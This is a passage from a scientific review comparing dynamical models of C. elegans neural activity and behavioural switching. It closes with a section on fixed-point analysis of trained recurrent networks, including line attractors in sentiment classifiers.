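The control signals u are sparse (zero most of the time), and the method learns them without behavioural labels. A standard regression, dynamic mode decomposition with control, then finds A and B. If z contains 100 neurons, A alone has 10,000 entries.

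The input u has to be sparse, because if it could take any value at every step, it could make up for any error in A and the model would reproduce every recording perfectly. A good reconstruction is therefore informative only if a few brief inputs are enough to produce it. Because the model is linear, it also has to treat at least one of the two behaviours as the slowly fading effect of an input. Fieseler, Zimmer and Kutz then looked for the input signals in earlier neural activity, a step the six-parameter model lacks, and report that they could predict transitions from neurons already known to take part in them and from some that were not.

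Voina, Brunton and Kutz (2024), in *Deep Generative Modeling for Identification of Noisy, Non-Stationary Dynamical Systems*, wanted the data to choose the equation. Their method, dynamic SINDy, offers a regression many candidate terms, keeps the few that matter, and uses a neural network to let the coefficients change over time. They applied it to one of Kato and colleagues' worms. With x as the first principal component and y as its rate of change, they arrived at

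y′ = −0.002x³ + 0.0087x² + 0.05x − 0.22y + u,

where u is always either −0.266 or 0.044.

This model resembles the six-parameter model, but u keeps one value for as long as a behaviour lasts instead of arriving in brief pulses. When u is −0.266, the only fixed point is a stable one at x = −5.25, which Voina and colleagues identify with reversal. When u is 0.044, that point is gone and there are stable points at −2.32, which they identify with forward crawling, and at 7.88, with a saddle between them at −1.19. The forward and reversal states therefore never exist at the same time, and the model stores the current behaviour in u. The forward state is also fragile, because with these coefficients it vanishes once u passes about 0.05.

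Nor did the data choose the cubic term. The automatic selection kept only a constant, x and x². Voina and colleagues then added y and x³ so that they could compare their equation with the one used by Morrison and colleagues. A quadratic crosses zero at most twice, and at most one of the crossings can be stable, so the equation as first selected could not have had two stable states at any single value of u. (They do report that, in the final equation, removing any term gives a poor fit or an unstable model.)

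The paper counts only four parameters in the equation, but the equation also needs the two values of u and the time of every switch. The neural network infers these from the same recording that the equation then reproduces. Runs of the equation from other starting points reused the same u. The equation has not yet been tested on predicting a switch or the activity of a second worm.

Voina and colleagues also tested switching linear models on artificial data in which they knew when the rule had changed. One test used the Lorenz system, which is chaotic and follows a path that moves irregularly between two lobes. The fitted regimes changed whenever the path crossed between lobes, and these times did not match the true changes in the rule. A regime can therefore mark a region of state space even when the system's rule has not changed.

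### Flow around a loop

In *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* (2019), Brennan and Proekt attempted a harder task, forecasting when a worm would next switch. They used the 15 neurons identified in all five of Kato and colleagues' worms. For each moment, they combined these neurons' activity and its rate of change with the same measurements from five earlier moments, spaced about 4 seconds apart. The resulting state has 180 numbers and covers roughly the last 20 seconds.

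They then estimated the probability of moving next from each recorded state to each nearby one. Activity tends to flow one way, so the table of these probabilities is not symmetric, and its complex eigenvalues identify cyclic motion. They gave each state a phase, which is its position around the cycle, and used clustering to assign it to one of two loops. The final model keeps only the phase and the loop, dividing the loops into 426 bins with probabilities of moving between them.

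Brennan and Proekt tested their model on 11 worms from Nichols and colleagues' study that they had not used to build it. These worms shared only 8 to 13 of the 15 neurons. Starting from bins in backward crawling, the model simulated the time until forward crawling began, up to about 30 seconds ahead. Across bins, the predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.74. A forecast based only on how long backward crawling usually lasts did worse and consistently predicted the switch too early. The model still did better than this forecast when they left out AVA, the neuron that defines the labels.

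This 30-second-ahead prediction is the strongest among these models, but it covers only exits from backward crawling. The correlation of 0.74 is between averages for each bin, and single switches are less predictable than these averages.

The successful forecast suggests that neural activity during backward crawling follows a path with an end, rather than staying near an attractor until random noise dislodges it. If noise ended the state, recent activity would be almost useless for predicting when. Forward crawling looks different, even in Brennan and Proekt's own analysis. Activity moves slowly there, and chance largely determines how long it stays. Parts of their probability table also have the pattern they expect from random motion near a point attractor. Their loop model therefore contains something like a fixed point as well.

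Zhou, Yu and Li (2024), in *Revealing neural dynamical structure of C. elegans with deep learning*, reached a similar mixture from the opposite starting point. They trained a three-layer neural network on recordings of 14 neurons from the same five worms to predict each neuron's rate of change, and added random noise. At a moderate noise level, the simulated activity follows two cycles. One goes from forward crawling to reversal, then to a turn, and then back to forward crawling. The other skips forward crawling and goes almost directly from the turn to reversal.

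The cycles that Zhou and colleagues call limit cycles need noise to keep going, which a true limit cycle does not. Without noise, every simulated path ends at a fixed point. The model has many stable fixed points, all in forward crawling or sustained reversal. Noise pushes the activity away from one of these points, and the rest of the dynamics carries it round to the next.

A bead on a ring shows how small the difference can be between a loop and a pair of attractors. Let θ be its angle, and let

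dθ/dt = ω − sin 2θ.

When ω is 1.01, the bead never stops. It slows to a speed of 0.01 at two opposite places, compared with about 2 at its fastest, and a lap takes about 44 units of time. When ω is 0.99, the bead comes to rest at one of two stable points, each with an unstable point about 8 degrees ahead of it. A small forward kick takes the bead past the unstable point and on to the other side of the ring, while leaving backwards would take a kick of 172 degrees. With some noise, the bead with two attractors therefore also goes round in one direction. So the one-way loop in Kato and colleagues' recordings is compatible with stable states, and we can't tell from the shape of the path whether there are any.

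Waiting times are more useful. If neural activity only slows down in a state and there is little noise, it takes about the same time on every cycle. If it stays in a state until noise pushes it out, it has many short stays and a few very long ones. By this test, the worm's two slow states may differ in kind. In Brennan and Proekt's analysis, reversals have a characteristic duration, while forward runs end more at random.

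Zhou and colleagues' model reproduces the path of the neural activity better than its timing. The simulated paths drift away from the recorded ones, but a shift in time reduces the error to around 5% in the cases they show. They attribute the mismatch to different waiting times at the stable states. They also say that the number of times the shorter cycle repeats before forward crawling resumes follows a geometric distribution, as if the worm made the same random choice each time. The average number of repeats is 1.5 in the data and 1.56 in the simulation. But they support the claim with goodness-of-fit p-values of 0.0008 and 0.0182, and in the usual form of that test such small values would be evidence against the distribution.

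### Chaos in place of noise

Megan Morrison, who led the six-parameter study, later helped to build a model with no stable state at either behaviour and no noise. Morrison and Young (2022), in *Chaotic heteroclinic networks as models of switching behavior in biological systems*, connect several saddles by paths, so that activity leaving one saddle heads towards the next. It arrives close to the saddle, slows down, and eventually leaves along the direction that repels. If it starts at a distance h from the incoming path, and that distance grows at rate λ, it reaches a distance R after a time

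t = ln(R/h)/λ.

Pauses can be long and vary in length without a valley. For example, with R = 1 and λ = 0.5, a path that arrives at a distance of 0.1 stays for 4.6 units of time, and one that arrives at 0.01 stays for 9.2.

In a smooth two-dimensional flow of this kind, activity would visit the same saddles in the same order, staying longer each time. Morrison and Young avoid this with a stepped rule. Just before activity reaches a saddle, the rule shifts it to one side or the other by an amount that depends on its exact position. Tiny differences in position then determine how long activity stays and which way it leaves, so the sequence looks random even though it is fully deterministic.

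This model was never fitted to neural activity. Its eigenvalues and the shape of its nudges were adjusted by hand until a network with four behaviours matched transition statistics from Nichols and colleagues, and a larger network approximated the switching probabilities of the hierarchical recurrent SLDS. These matches are not predictions, because the statistics guided the design, but they show that such statistics can't be used to distinguish deterministic chaos from chance.

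The network can also retain information about its past activity, which the six-parameter model does badly. In Nichols and colleagues' data, the longer a worm had been in the forward state, the more likely it was to become quiescent instead of reversing. A four-state Markov chain cannot reproduce this, because its chance of each exit does not depend on how long the visit has lasted. In the network, the distance from the path affects both how long the visit lasts and which exit follows. If nearby paths converge only weakly during a turn, that distance can also carry information through forward crawling to the next reversal. Kato and colleagues found such a link between turns and the reversals that follow.

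A more biological model gives each neuron its own stable states. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulate 15 neurons involved in crawling. Without input, each neuron follows a cubic rule with a low and a high stable state, adjusted by a constant that favours one or the other. The connectome determines which neurons are linked, and regressions on 22 recordings from a different laboratory set the strengths and signs of the synapses. The simulated neurons switch between forward and backward groups much as the recorded ones do, but they receive the recorded activity of 112 other neurons throughout the simulation. As in the six-parameter model, much of the information about when to switch may come from outside the model.

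### Several rules at once

The models with regimes assume that the whole recorded nervous system follows one rule at a time. Yezerets, Mudrik and Charles (2025), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity*, drop that assumption. In their model,

zₜ = (c₁ₜF₁ + c₂ₜF₂ + … + c₁₀ₜF₁₀)zₜ₋₁.

The ten matrices F stay fixed for each worm, while the weights c can change at every step. A penalty pushes the weights towards zero, so the model uses only some of the matrices at once. An SLDS is roughly the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

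Yezerets and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of 12 worms recorded by Kato and colleagues, including seven exposed to changing oxygen. The same combinations of weights tended to recur with the same behaviours, but in slightly different proportions. In one worm, a single matrix dominated early in sustained reversals and another gradually replaced it, while the behavioural label stayed the same. A switching model would have to represent this gradual change as either one regime or an abrupt switch between two.

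A classifier using only the weights identified whether a moment came from the first or second half of a recording with about 85% accuracy. The halves were distinguishable even in four of the five worms whose oxygen never changed. Brennan and Proekt's method, the six-parameter model and the hierarchical SLDS all assume that the dynamics stay the same throughout a recording. Slow changes in the worm could break that assumption, although drift in the imaging might also make the halves distinguishable.

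The model's R² of 0.70 to 0.87 measures how well ten dimensions reconstruct the activity after the model has used that same activity to infer their values, not how well the model forecasts. PCA with enough components could score well on it without any dynamics. The model is also very flexible, with 1,000 numbers in its ten matrices and up to 30,000 weights for a recording with 3,000 images. Continuous variation within a behaviour may well be real, but a model this flexible would probably find some in any noisy recording. *Modeling Dynamics on a Canonical Neural Manifold* (Akobian, 2025) adds control inputs to the same model and applies it to activity from 23 worms, to try to separate the worm's own dynamics from whatever is driving them.

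### Comparing the fits

| Model | Recordings | Size | Test | Forward and backward crawling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical recurrent SLDS | Kato's 5 worms; 44 others in a separate fit | 8 linear rules, with a version for each worm | Held-out likelihood; 8 shared regimes beat 14 unshared ones | Regimes, three of which converge on a point |
| Linear model with control | Whole-brain recordings | One matrix plus sparse inputs | Reconstruction | Effects of inputs on a system with one fixed point |
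| Brennan and Proekt | Kato's 5 worms; 11 others for testing | 426 bins | Correlation of 0.74 with switch times in new worms | Parts of two loops |
| Zhou and colleagues | Kato's 5 worms | A three-layer neural network | About 5% error after a time shift | Many fixed points, with noise driving two cycles |
| Morrison and Young (2022) | None; published statistics | Hand-set eigenvalues and nudges | Match to the statistics used for tuning | Saddles |
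| Voina and colleagues | One of Kato's worms | 4 coefficients, 2 input levels and the switch times | Reconstruction | Fixed points that exist at different input levels |
| Yezerets and colleagues | 12 of Kato's worms | 10 matrices plus changing weights | Reconstruction, R² of 0.70 to 0.87 | Changing mixtures of rules |

These scores can't be ranked because they measure different things. In the table, only the hierarchical SLDS and Brennan and Proekt's model have a score on held-out data, and even those two scores would be hard to compare. A good fit to these recordings therefore doesn't show whether a behaviour is a fixed point, part of a loop or a regime.

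More recordings of the same kind might not show which model is right. The recorded paths stay close together, so they seldom show whether activity that has strayed from a state returns to it. Where there are no data, each model's predictions depend on its assumptions. A perturbation test could show whether activity returns, and forecasts of individual switch times would also help in comparing the models.

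### What the models agree on

The models differ much less in the sequence of behaviors. Forward crawling leads to a reversal, the reversal to a turn, and the turn either to forward crawling or to another reversal. In the transition statistics that Morrison and Young used, 95% of reversals were followed by a turn.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because the labels follow the rise and fall of AVA, and a signal that rises and falls has to pass through its stages in order. The models that did not use labels are better evidence. The hierarchical SLDS found the same sequence, with separate regimes for ventral turns, in which RIV and SMDV become active, and dorsal turns, in which SMDD does. Brennan and Proekt also built their loops without labels, and most points on them each corresponded to a single behaviour.

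The sequence also recurs across animals. Brennan and Proekt built loops from four worms and used them to identify the behaviour of the fifth. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 83% when they built the loops from all five. The loops worked even though single neurons differ consistently between worms. During backward crawling, for example, the left RIM neuron had a different pattern in different animals. When Brennan and Proekt averaged each neuron over four worms and tried to detect the start of backward crawling in the fifth, they did no better than chance. *Generalizable Machine Learning in Neuroscience Using Graph Neural Networks* (2021) also notes that models often do poorly on animals they were not trained on, although the animals behave alike.

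The models differ in which parts the worms share. The hierarchical SLDS uses the same link between neurons and position for every worm, and lets the rules of motion vary a little. Yezerets and colleagues also fitted a joint model to the seven worms with changing oxygen, in which the worms share the matrices but each has its own link between neurons and position. This joint model reconstructs the activity about as well as the separate models do. But it has 70 matrices, enough to give every worm ten of its own, so its success is only weak evidence that the worms share their dynamics.

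## What recordings of freely moving worms show

Most of the recordings behind the rival models came from worms that couldn't crawl. In *Decoding locomotion from population neural activity in moving C. elegans*, Hallinen, Dempsey and colleagues (2021) recorded the same neurons in three worms as they crawled through a fluid-filled chip and after a pump added a paralysing drug. The correlations between neurons changed more from before to after paralysis than they did between comparable stretches of recordings from 11 worms that kept moving. In one worm, some neurons that had been quiet when AVA was active became active along with it, and others changed in the opposite way.

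PCA finds its directions from these correlations, so a moving worm and a paralysed one have different principal components. Hallinen and colleagues plotted the activity along the first three components of the paralysed period. The paths after paralysis were more orderly and repetitive than those before it, much like the loop in Kato and colleagues' recordings. The plot probably exaggerates the difference, because directions chosen to fit one part of a recording usually fit another part less well. But the most regular cycles came from a worm that had already been immobile for many minutes, so the neat loop seems to result partly from restraint.

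### Reading movement from many neurons

Hallinen and colleagues also measured how well they could decode a moving worm's behaviour from its neurons. They used the 11 worms that kept moving, with a median of 121 recorded neurons, and estimated velocity and body curvature from a weighted sum of every neuron's activity and its rate of change. They fitted the weights on 60% of each recording and tested them on the other 40%. The median R² was 0.56 for velocity and 0.29 for curvature. These scores are for movement at the same moment as the neural activity, so they don't measure forecasting.

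Control worms carried a fluorescent protein that doesn't respond to calcium, so any ability to predict their movements had to come from cells shifting and deforming under the microscope. Their median scores were 0.30 for velocity and 0.04 for curvature. The velocity score of 0.56 is therefore less impressive than it looks, although one worm reached 0.76, compared with 0.43 for its best single neuron. AVA, which supplied the labels for the six-parameter model, tracks speed during backward crawling but carries little information about it during forward crawling.

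To reach 90% of its full performance, the method needed a median of 27 neurons for velocity and 31 for curvature, with only seven neurons in both groups. This shows that each signal is spread over many neurons, each of which follows it imperfectly. Using 27 neurons doesn't make velocity 27-dimensional, because a weighted sum of their activity is still a single number.

In some worms, one neuron peaked during certain reversals and a different neuron peaked during others, though the reversals looked alike. Hallinen and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reversal may be different behaviours, or that separate pathways can start the same behaviour. The six-parameter model can't distinguish such reversals.

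### Neurons that average the recent past

Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, worked in the other direction and predicted each neuron's activity from the worm's behaviour. They recorded 14 worms for 16 minutes each as the animals explored a surface with a little food on it, and followed about 143 head neurons per worm. If n is a neuron's activity relative to its baseline, their model is

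nₜ = g(cᵥvₜ + cₕhₜ + cₚpₜ)/(τ + 1) + τnₜ₋₁/(τ + 1),

where v is velocity, h is head curvature and p is the rate of feeding. The factor g takes one value when the worm moves forward and another when it moves backward. When τ is 0, the neuron depends only on current behaviour. When τ is large, it averages over the recent past.

About 59% of the neurons encoded at least one of the three behaviours, and roughly a third of those encoded more than one. When Atanas and colleagues paired each worm's neurons with a different worm's behaviour, the share encoding at least one behaviour fell to 2.7%. A past movement's influence on a neuron's activity halved in 0.9 to 31.7 seconds, depending on the neuron. In the slowest neurons, a movement from 20 seconds ago still has about 65% of the weight of a present one. The nervous system therefore has the kind of memory that the six-parameter model lacks.

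A linear decoder could use the activity at one moment to recover the worm's velocity over at least the previous 20 seconds, but not to predict its future velocity. This weighs against the idea that the control signal u(t) can be found in neural activity before each switch. Brennan and Proekt did forecast the end of the backward-crawling state, but they used a stretch of past activity from immobilised worms. Their method might not work in moving worms, which lack the long reversal plateau.

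The relationship between neurons and behaviour also changes with time. Atanas and colleagues fitted their model separately to the two halves of each recording and found that about 31% of the behaviour-encoding neurons had changed what they encoded or how. This is consistent with the slow changes that the dLDS model captured in immobilised worms. In many recordings, a large group of neurons changed together within a short time. A switching model could represent such a change, but it would need regimes for broader states lasting minutes as well as for forward and backward crawling.

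A brief shock can bring on one of these longer states. Atanas and colleagues heated the surface around a worm's head by 10°C for one second, and the temperature returned to normal within three more seconds. For minutes afterwards, the worms reversed more and ate less. About 35% of the neurons that encode behaviour changed how they encoded it at the time of the shock, compared with 24% in worms that received no shock. The long response could mean that neural activity had entered a stable state, but a chemical signal that wears off slowly would look much the same, and the worms did return to normal within an hour.

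### A switching model of moving worms

Buck (2025), in *Distinct neural state dynamics associated with motor state transitions in C. elegans*, fitted a recurrent SLDS to the recordings from Atanas and colleagues. The model's states matched the measured behaviours well, and some corresponded to different versions of the same movement, such as reversals of different lengths. Buck could decode these versions from neural activity before the worm carried them out.

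That can be consistent with the failure to predict velocity from the same data, because the tasks are different. A linear decoder that has to forecast velocity at every moment could fail even if the activity just before a reversal contains information about the reversal's length.

Buck then used the model to design an experiment. RIM took part in the state that promoted sustained reversals, so inhibiting RIM should suppress sustained reversals but still allow short ones. Buck inhibited RIM with a drug that acts on genetically modified neurons, and foraging worms reversed less often and for less time. This is one of the few experiments in which a fitted switching model led to a new perturbation. However, earlier experiments had already shown that RIM lengthens reversals, so the prediction was not risky. The result doesn't depend on whether the regime contains a stable fixed point.

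### Mating

A male worm has a large, separate circuit in his tail for mating. He searches for a partner, backs along her body, turns when he reaches either end, stops at the vulva and copulates. In *Natural sensory context drives diverse brain-wide activity during C. elegans mating*, Susoy, Hung and colleagues recorded this circuit in seven males for 5 to 10 minutes each and identified 76 of its neurons, about three-quarters of the total.

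A linear decoder was trained on six males and tested on the seventh. Its mean R² was 0.37 for tail velocity, 0.31 for distance from the vulva and 0.16 for the position of the spicules, the organs a male inserts during mating. Hallinen and colleagues got higher scores, but on an easier test. They couldn't match neurons between worms, so they fitted a new decoder to each one and never tested it on a different worm.

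Susoy and colleagues also compared the correlations between neurons during searching, scanning (moving along the partner's body), copulation and rest. These correlations were more similar between two males in the same state than between two states in one male. For example, the sensory neurons HOA and HOB are both active when the male detects the vulva, but during copulation HOA's activity rises and HOB's falls. One fixed set of principal components would therefore describe some parts of mating much better than others.

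Yet mating also provides evidence of an all-or-none switch. A group of sensory neurons normally becomes active when the male's tail is at the vulva. After the researchers destroyed HOA, these neurons became active in bursts elsewhere on the partner's body, and the male stopped and tried to mate there. Destroying PCB or PCC as well reduced these false alarms, but destroying HOB as well did not. Susoy and colleagues infer that some of the neurons excite one another until a weak signal becomes a full response. Mutual excitation can create two stable states, but it can also just amplify a signal briefly, and the activity in these males came in bursts instead of staying on.

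### How many dimensions?

Mineault and colleagues reported roughly 30 well-estimated dimensions in the worm's neural activity, about a tenth of the number of neurons it has (302). They used shared variance component analysis, which looks for patterns shared by two groups of neurons and checks them on data not used to find them. This method doesn't count activity that occurs in only one neuron, even if that neuron is important.

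The estimated number of dimensions grows as a power of the number of neurons recorded. If the exponent were 0.5, for example, going from 140 neurons to all 302 would raise the estimate by 47%. That extrapolation is short for the worm, but for the mouse it is so long that estimates range from about 10,000 dimensions to about a million.

The number of components needed in PCA depends on how much variance one wants to keep. In the moving worms recorded by Atanas and colleagues, the first three components explained 42% of the variance, and 18 were needed to reach 75%. In the immobilised worms used for the six-parameter model, two components explained 18% to 23%. These percentages can't show whether neural activity is simpler in moving or immobilised worms, because the studies used different microscopes and processed the signals differently, and measurement noise adds to the variance that the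 first components miss.

Sensory input matters as well as movement. Rusu, Cecere and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for analyzing global Caenorhabditis elegans neural activity*, held worms still and sent pulses of food bacteria past their noses. Three components accounted for only about 37% of the variance. They got a better summary from an eight-dimensional hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits branching hierarchies. One direction separated sensory neurons that respond to food arriving from those that respond to food leaving, and two others matched forward–backward and dorsal–ventral movement. Each point in this space is a neuron, and neurons with similar activity lie close together. In a state space each point is a moment, so the eight dimensions can't be compared directly with the 30 or the 18.

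### One command among many signals

Neural activity can take many dimensions to describe even when it carries a simple command. Suppose each of 100 neurons has a variance of 1, of which 0.3 comes from a command they all share and 0.7 is independent of everything else. The first principal component then accounts for 30.7% of the total variance and each of the others for 0.7%, so it takes 65 components to reach 75%. The command has only one dimension, and the first component matches it almost perfectly because adding up the neurons cancels most of their independent activity.

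In a real worm, the remaining activity is not all noise. Atanas and colleagues subtracted the activity their model could explain and found almost no information about velocity, head bending or feeding in what was left. Some of this leftover activity may come from the senses, internal states such as hunger, or behaviours they didn't measure. *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes a similar arrangement in mice, whose brain-wide activity represents behaviour along directions at right angles to those representing sensory input.

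However, the command and the other signals are not fully independent. *An intrinsic neuronal manifold underlies brain-wide hierarchical organization of behavior* reports that a low-dimensional pattern dominates brain-wide activity in freely moving worms and follows their main sequence of actions. This pattern also acts as a gate, so many neurons encode faster movements only during particular actions. Atanas and colleagues found something similar in the neuron RMDD, which is more active during dorsal head bends when the worm moves forward and during ventral ones when it moves backward. A model that keeps only the first few components would capture the dominant pattern but miss the faster movements.

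Part of the shared pattern is feedback from moving. Fieseler (2024), in *Brain-wide manifold-organized hierarchical encoding of behaviors in C. elegans*, found that most of the neuron classes involved help generate motor commands, but some respond to sensations the worm's own actions produce. Oxygen and carbon dioxide sensing alone accounts for about 12% of these neurons. A neuron can therefore have a large weight in the first component without helping cause the behaviour.

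### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Recordings alone can't separate causes from feedback. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, came close to the experiment Dalrymple had wanted. They immobilised 113 worms, activated one neuron at a time with a focused laser, and recorded the response across the head. They delivered a new stimulus every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm, which allows for about 9,000 stimulations in total.

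Randi and colleagues measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 6% of them, the second neuron responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram passed a test for having no response. They also simulated how signals should spread through the whole diagram, including indirect routes. The simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have (R² was below zero). Fitting the strength and sign of each connection to the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

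One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without a synapse. For example, the neuron RID strongly activated three types of neuron that, based on the wiring, should hardly have responded. In mutants with a defect in this kind of release, the responses were weaker or absent. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

The measured responses were better than the wiring at predicting which neurons rise and fall together without stimulation. The prediction improved markedly when the simulation drove just six neurons instead of all of them. That fits the idea that a few neurons set the brain-wide pattern, but Randi and colleagues chose those six because they gave the best match. The genetic changes needed for the experiment also slowed the worms, which averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to crawl, compared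 with 0.15 for ordinary worms.

### Have these experiments tested the attractors?

None of these perturbations tests whether forward and backward crawling are attractors. A direct test would push the activity partway from one state towards the other and check whether it returns, then push it further and check whether it settles in the other state. The ball in two valleys should roll back after a push from 1 to 0.2 but settle in the other valley after a push from 1 to −0.2.

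Randi and colleagues activated single neurons, used stimuli meant to evoke only modest responses, and averaged the results over trials and animals. If some stimuli had pushed the activity over a border and others had not, the average would have looked like a moderate response that no single trial produced. The responses varied a good deal from trial to trial, perhaps partly because of the worm's state at the time. Sorting the trials by whether AVA was active just before the stimulus would be an easy first check of this. Pushing the activity across a border might well require stimulating several neurons at once, which Randi and colleagues leave to future work. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites an experiment in which inhibiting several highly connected neurons disrupted correlations across the brain. This shows what the shared pattern depends on but doesn't establish whether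 it has stable states.

*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* applies the same one-at-a-time stimulation to a simulated crawling circuit. Before any stimulus, the circuit's activity settles at a fixed point where forward neurons are more active than reversal neurons. This resting state favours forward crawling, whereas the six-parameter model can rest in either behaviour.

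Natural stimuli perturb neural activity less precisely. Zimmer, in *Neuronal dynamics underlying behavioral response variability during sensorimotor transformation*, reports that worms exposed to 21% oxygen briefly crawl backward in about 60% of trials and make a sustained fast run forward in the rest. *An inhibitory acetylcholine receptor gates context-dependent mechanosensory processing in C. elegans* reports that a worm is less likely to reverse if it is touched during a turn. Two distinct outcomes would be expected if a stimulus left the activity sometimes on one side of a border between attractors and sometimes on the other. But the main alternative, a loop, would also respond differently at different points, so these experiments don't favour attractors over it.

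### A simple description over longer times

The worm's posture is much simpler than its neural activity. Stephens, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2011), in *The emergence of long timescales and stereotyped behaviors in C. elegans*, describe a space of body shapes in which four dimensions capture about 95% of the variance. In an earlier study, *Dimensionality and Dynamics in the Behavior of C. elegans*, they derived equations of motion from videos of crawling worms and found several attractors, which they proposed as a rigorous definition of behavioural states.

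When random noise is added, the equations predict jumps between attractors that correspond to sudden reversals. Stephens and colleagues conclude that the worm doesn't need a command for each reversal, because distinct and long-lasting behaviours can emerge from the dynamics of movement. The six-parameter model, by contrast, relies on control signals. A later model by Stephens and colleagues has seven dimensions and is chaotic, so small differences in posture can grow into large ones without noise.

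The motor sequence therefore seems to be low-dimensional, but the nervous system as a whole does not. A few behaviours and the rules for switching between them may be enough to predict whether a worm will be crawling forward in half a minute. Explaining how it steers, feeds or responds to a smell will take many more dimensions. Even the simpler description may need revising every few minutes if the switching rules change with the worm's broader state.

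We can't determine what the neurons are doing from the posture models. A worm's body can bend in a limited number of ways, so its shape could follow simple rules even if its neural activity did not. An attractor in posture might also depend partly on the muscles and the surface under the worm, in which case a paralysed worm would not have it.

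## Small recurrent networks whose equations are known

The worm models disagree partly because nobody can write down the worm's own rule of motion. A trained recurrent network comes with its rule:

hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, xₜ),

where h is the hidden state and x is the input, so researchers can search the equation itself for fixed points.

### Searching for fixed points

Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the black box* (2013), hold the input constant and look for states that minimise

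q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|²,

which is half the squared length of the network's next step. At a fixed point the step has no length, so q is zero. The search usually starts from states that the network passed through while doing its task, and it adjusts h little by little to lower q.

These adjustments don't follow the network's own dynamics, so the search can find unstable points too. In the two-valley example, a ball released at x = 0.1 creeps away from the hilltop to the valley floor at 1, but the search goes to the hilltop at 0 because that is the nearest point where the ball would stay still. The search can find saddles in the same way.

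The search can also stop where q is very small but not zero. In the tilted landscape with u = 0.4, where the left valley has just vanished, q still has a minimum of about 0.000001 at x = −0.58. Such slow points can matter for a computation, so researchers often study them too. Whether a slow point counts as an approximate fixed point depends on the threshold for q.

The next step is to replace F near each fixed point h* with a linear rule:

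hₜ₊₁ − h* ≈ J(hₜ − h*) + Bxₜ.

J is the Jacobian, and B gives the effect of a small input. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear rule behaves qualitatively like the network close to the fixed point, unless an eigenvalue of J has magnitude exactly 1. A perfect line attractor is one of these exceptions. Line attractors are among the method's best-known results, but the exception seems to have caused little trouble in practice.

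Sussillo and Barak demonstrated the method on a three-bit memory, a sine-wave generator controlled by its input, and a network that averaged two successive inputs. They were able to use each network's fixed points, slow points and linear rules to work out how it did its task.

### A line attractor that counts words

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the search to a more practical task, judging whether reviews are positive or negative. They trained four types of recurrent network on three datasets. Their main example is an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it remembers, trained on Yelp reviews.

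Two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variance in the trained network's activity, while an untrained network's activity was spread over many more dimensions. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the output layer's readout direction. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along the curve, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position on the curve therefore represents the running total of positive and negative words.

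The eigenvalues show how long the score lasts. A displacement along a direction with eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of |λ| with each word, which gives a time constant of

τ = |1/ln|λ||.

The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. By the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, the first word keeps about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction and 17% along the next two.

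The network also has to keep uninformative words from changing the score. If ℓ and r are the left and right eigenvectors for the slowest direction, an input x leaves a lasting displacement of r(ℓ·Bx). A word can therefore shift the state a long way but have almost no lasting effect if Bx is perpendicular to ℓ. Positive and negative words had large effects of opposite sign along ℓ, and neutral words had effects near zero.

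Maheswaranathan and colleagues also started the network from states chosen at random from its normal activity and let it run without input. Its activity almost stopped changing within a few steps, as expected for a line attractor. The test shows little about larger disturbances, because the network started only from states it normally visits, but nobody has run such a direct test on the worm.

The linear rules worked less well as a replacement for the network. Given the true state at every step, they predicted the next one with an error of about 10%. When they ran on their own predictions, the errors built up and the rules classified reviews much less accurately. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the task hardly needs a nonlinear model.

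If the network mainly counts words, a simple classifier that ignores word order should be nearly as accurate. On Yelp reviews, such a classifier scored 93.4%, against 95.1% for the LSTM. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four types of network. The line attractor does not explain how a network might handle a phrase such as "not bad", where order matters.

Nearly all the combinations of network and dataset had the same mechanism, but their task had a single scale from bad to good, which suits a single line. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that sort requests by purpose, such as adding a song to a playlist. On a balanced dataset, the activity formed a separate cluster for each purpose. Networks that do the same job can differ in the number and type of their fixed points, depending on their parameters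 and on whether they are LSTMs or another gated design, the GRU.

### Learning the fixed points with the network

An ordinary search returns a list of fixed points but doesn't say which one to use at a given state. Researchers usually take the nearest. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train a second network, E, to make the choice. It takes the current state of a linear model, a, and returns a point e around which to build the next linear rule:

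aₜ = e + J(e)(aₜ₋₁ − e) + B(e)xₜ, where e = E(aₜ₋₁).

J(e) and B(e) are derivatives of F, so they come from the recurrent network's weights. Smith and colleagues train everything together, requiring that the recurrent network and the linear model both do the task, that e be close to a fixed point of F, and that a stay close to h.

In an ordinary SLDS, the modeler has to choose the number of regimes. In this model, each distinct e acts as a regime, and E can produce a few of them or a continuous line. But the model has no noise, so it can't represent random switching. Its forecasts were much more accurate than those of the usual linear rules, even though the model ran through whole trials on its own while the linear rules received the true state at every step.

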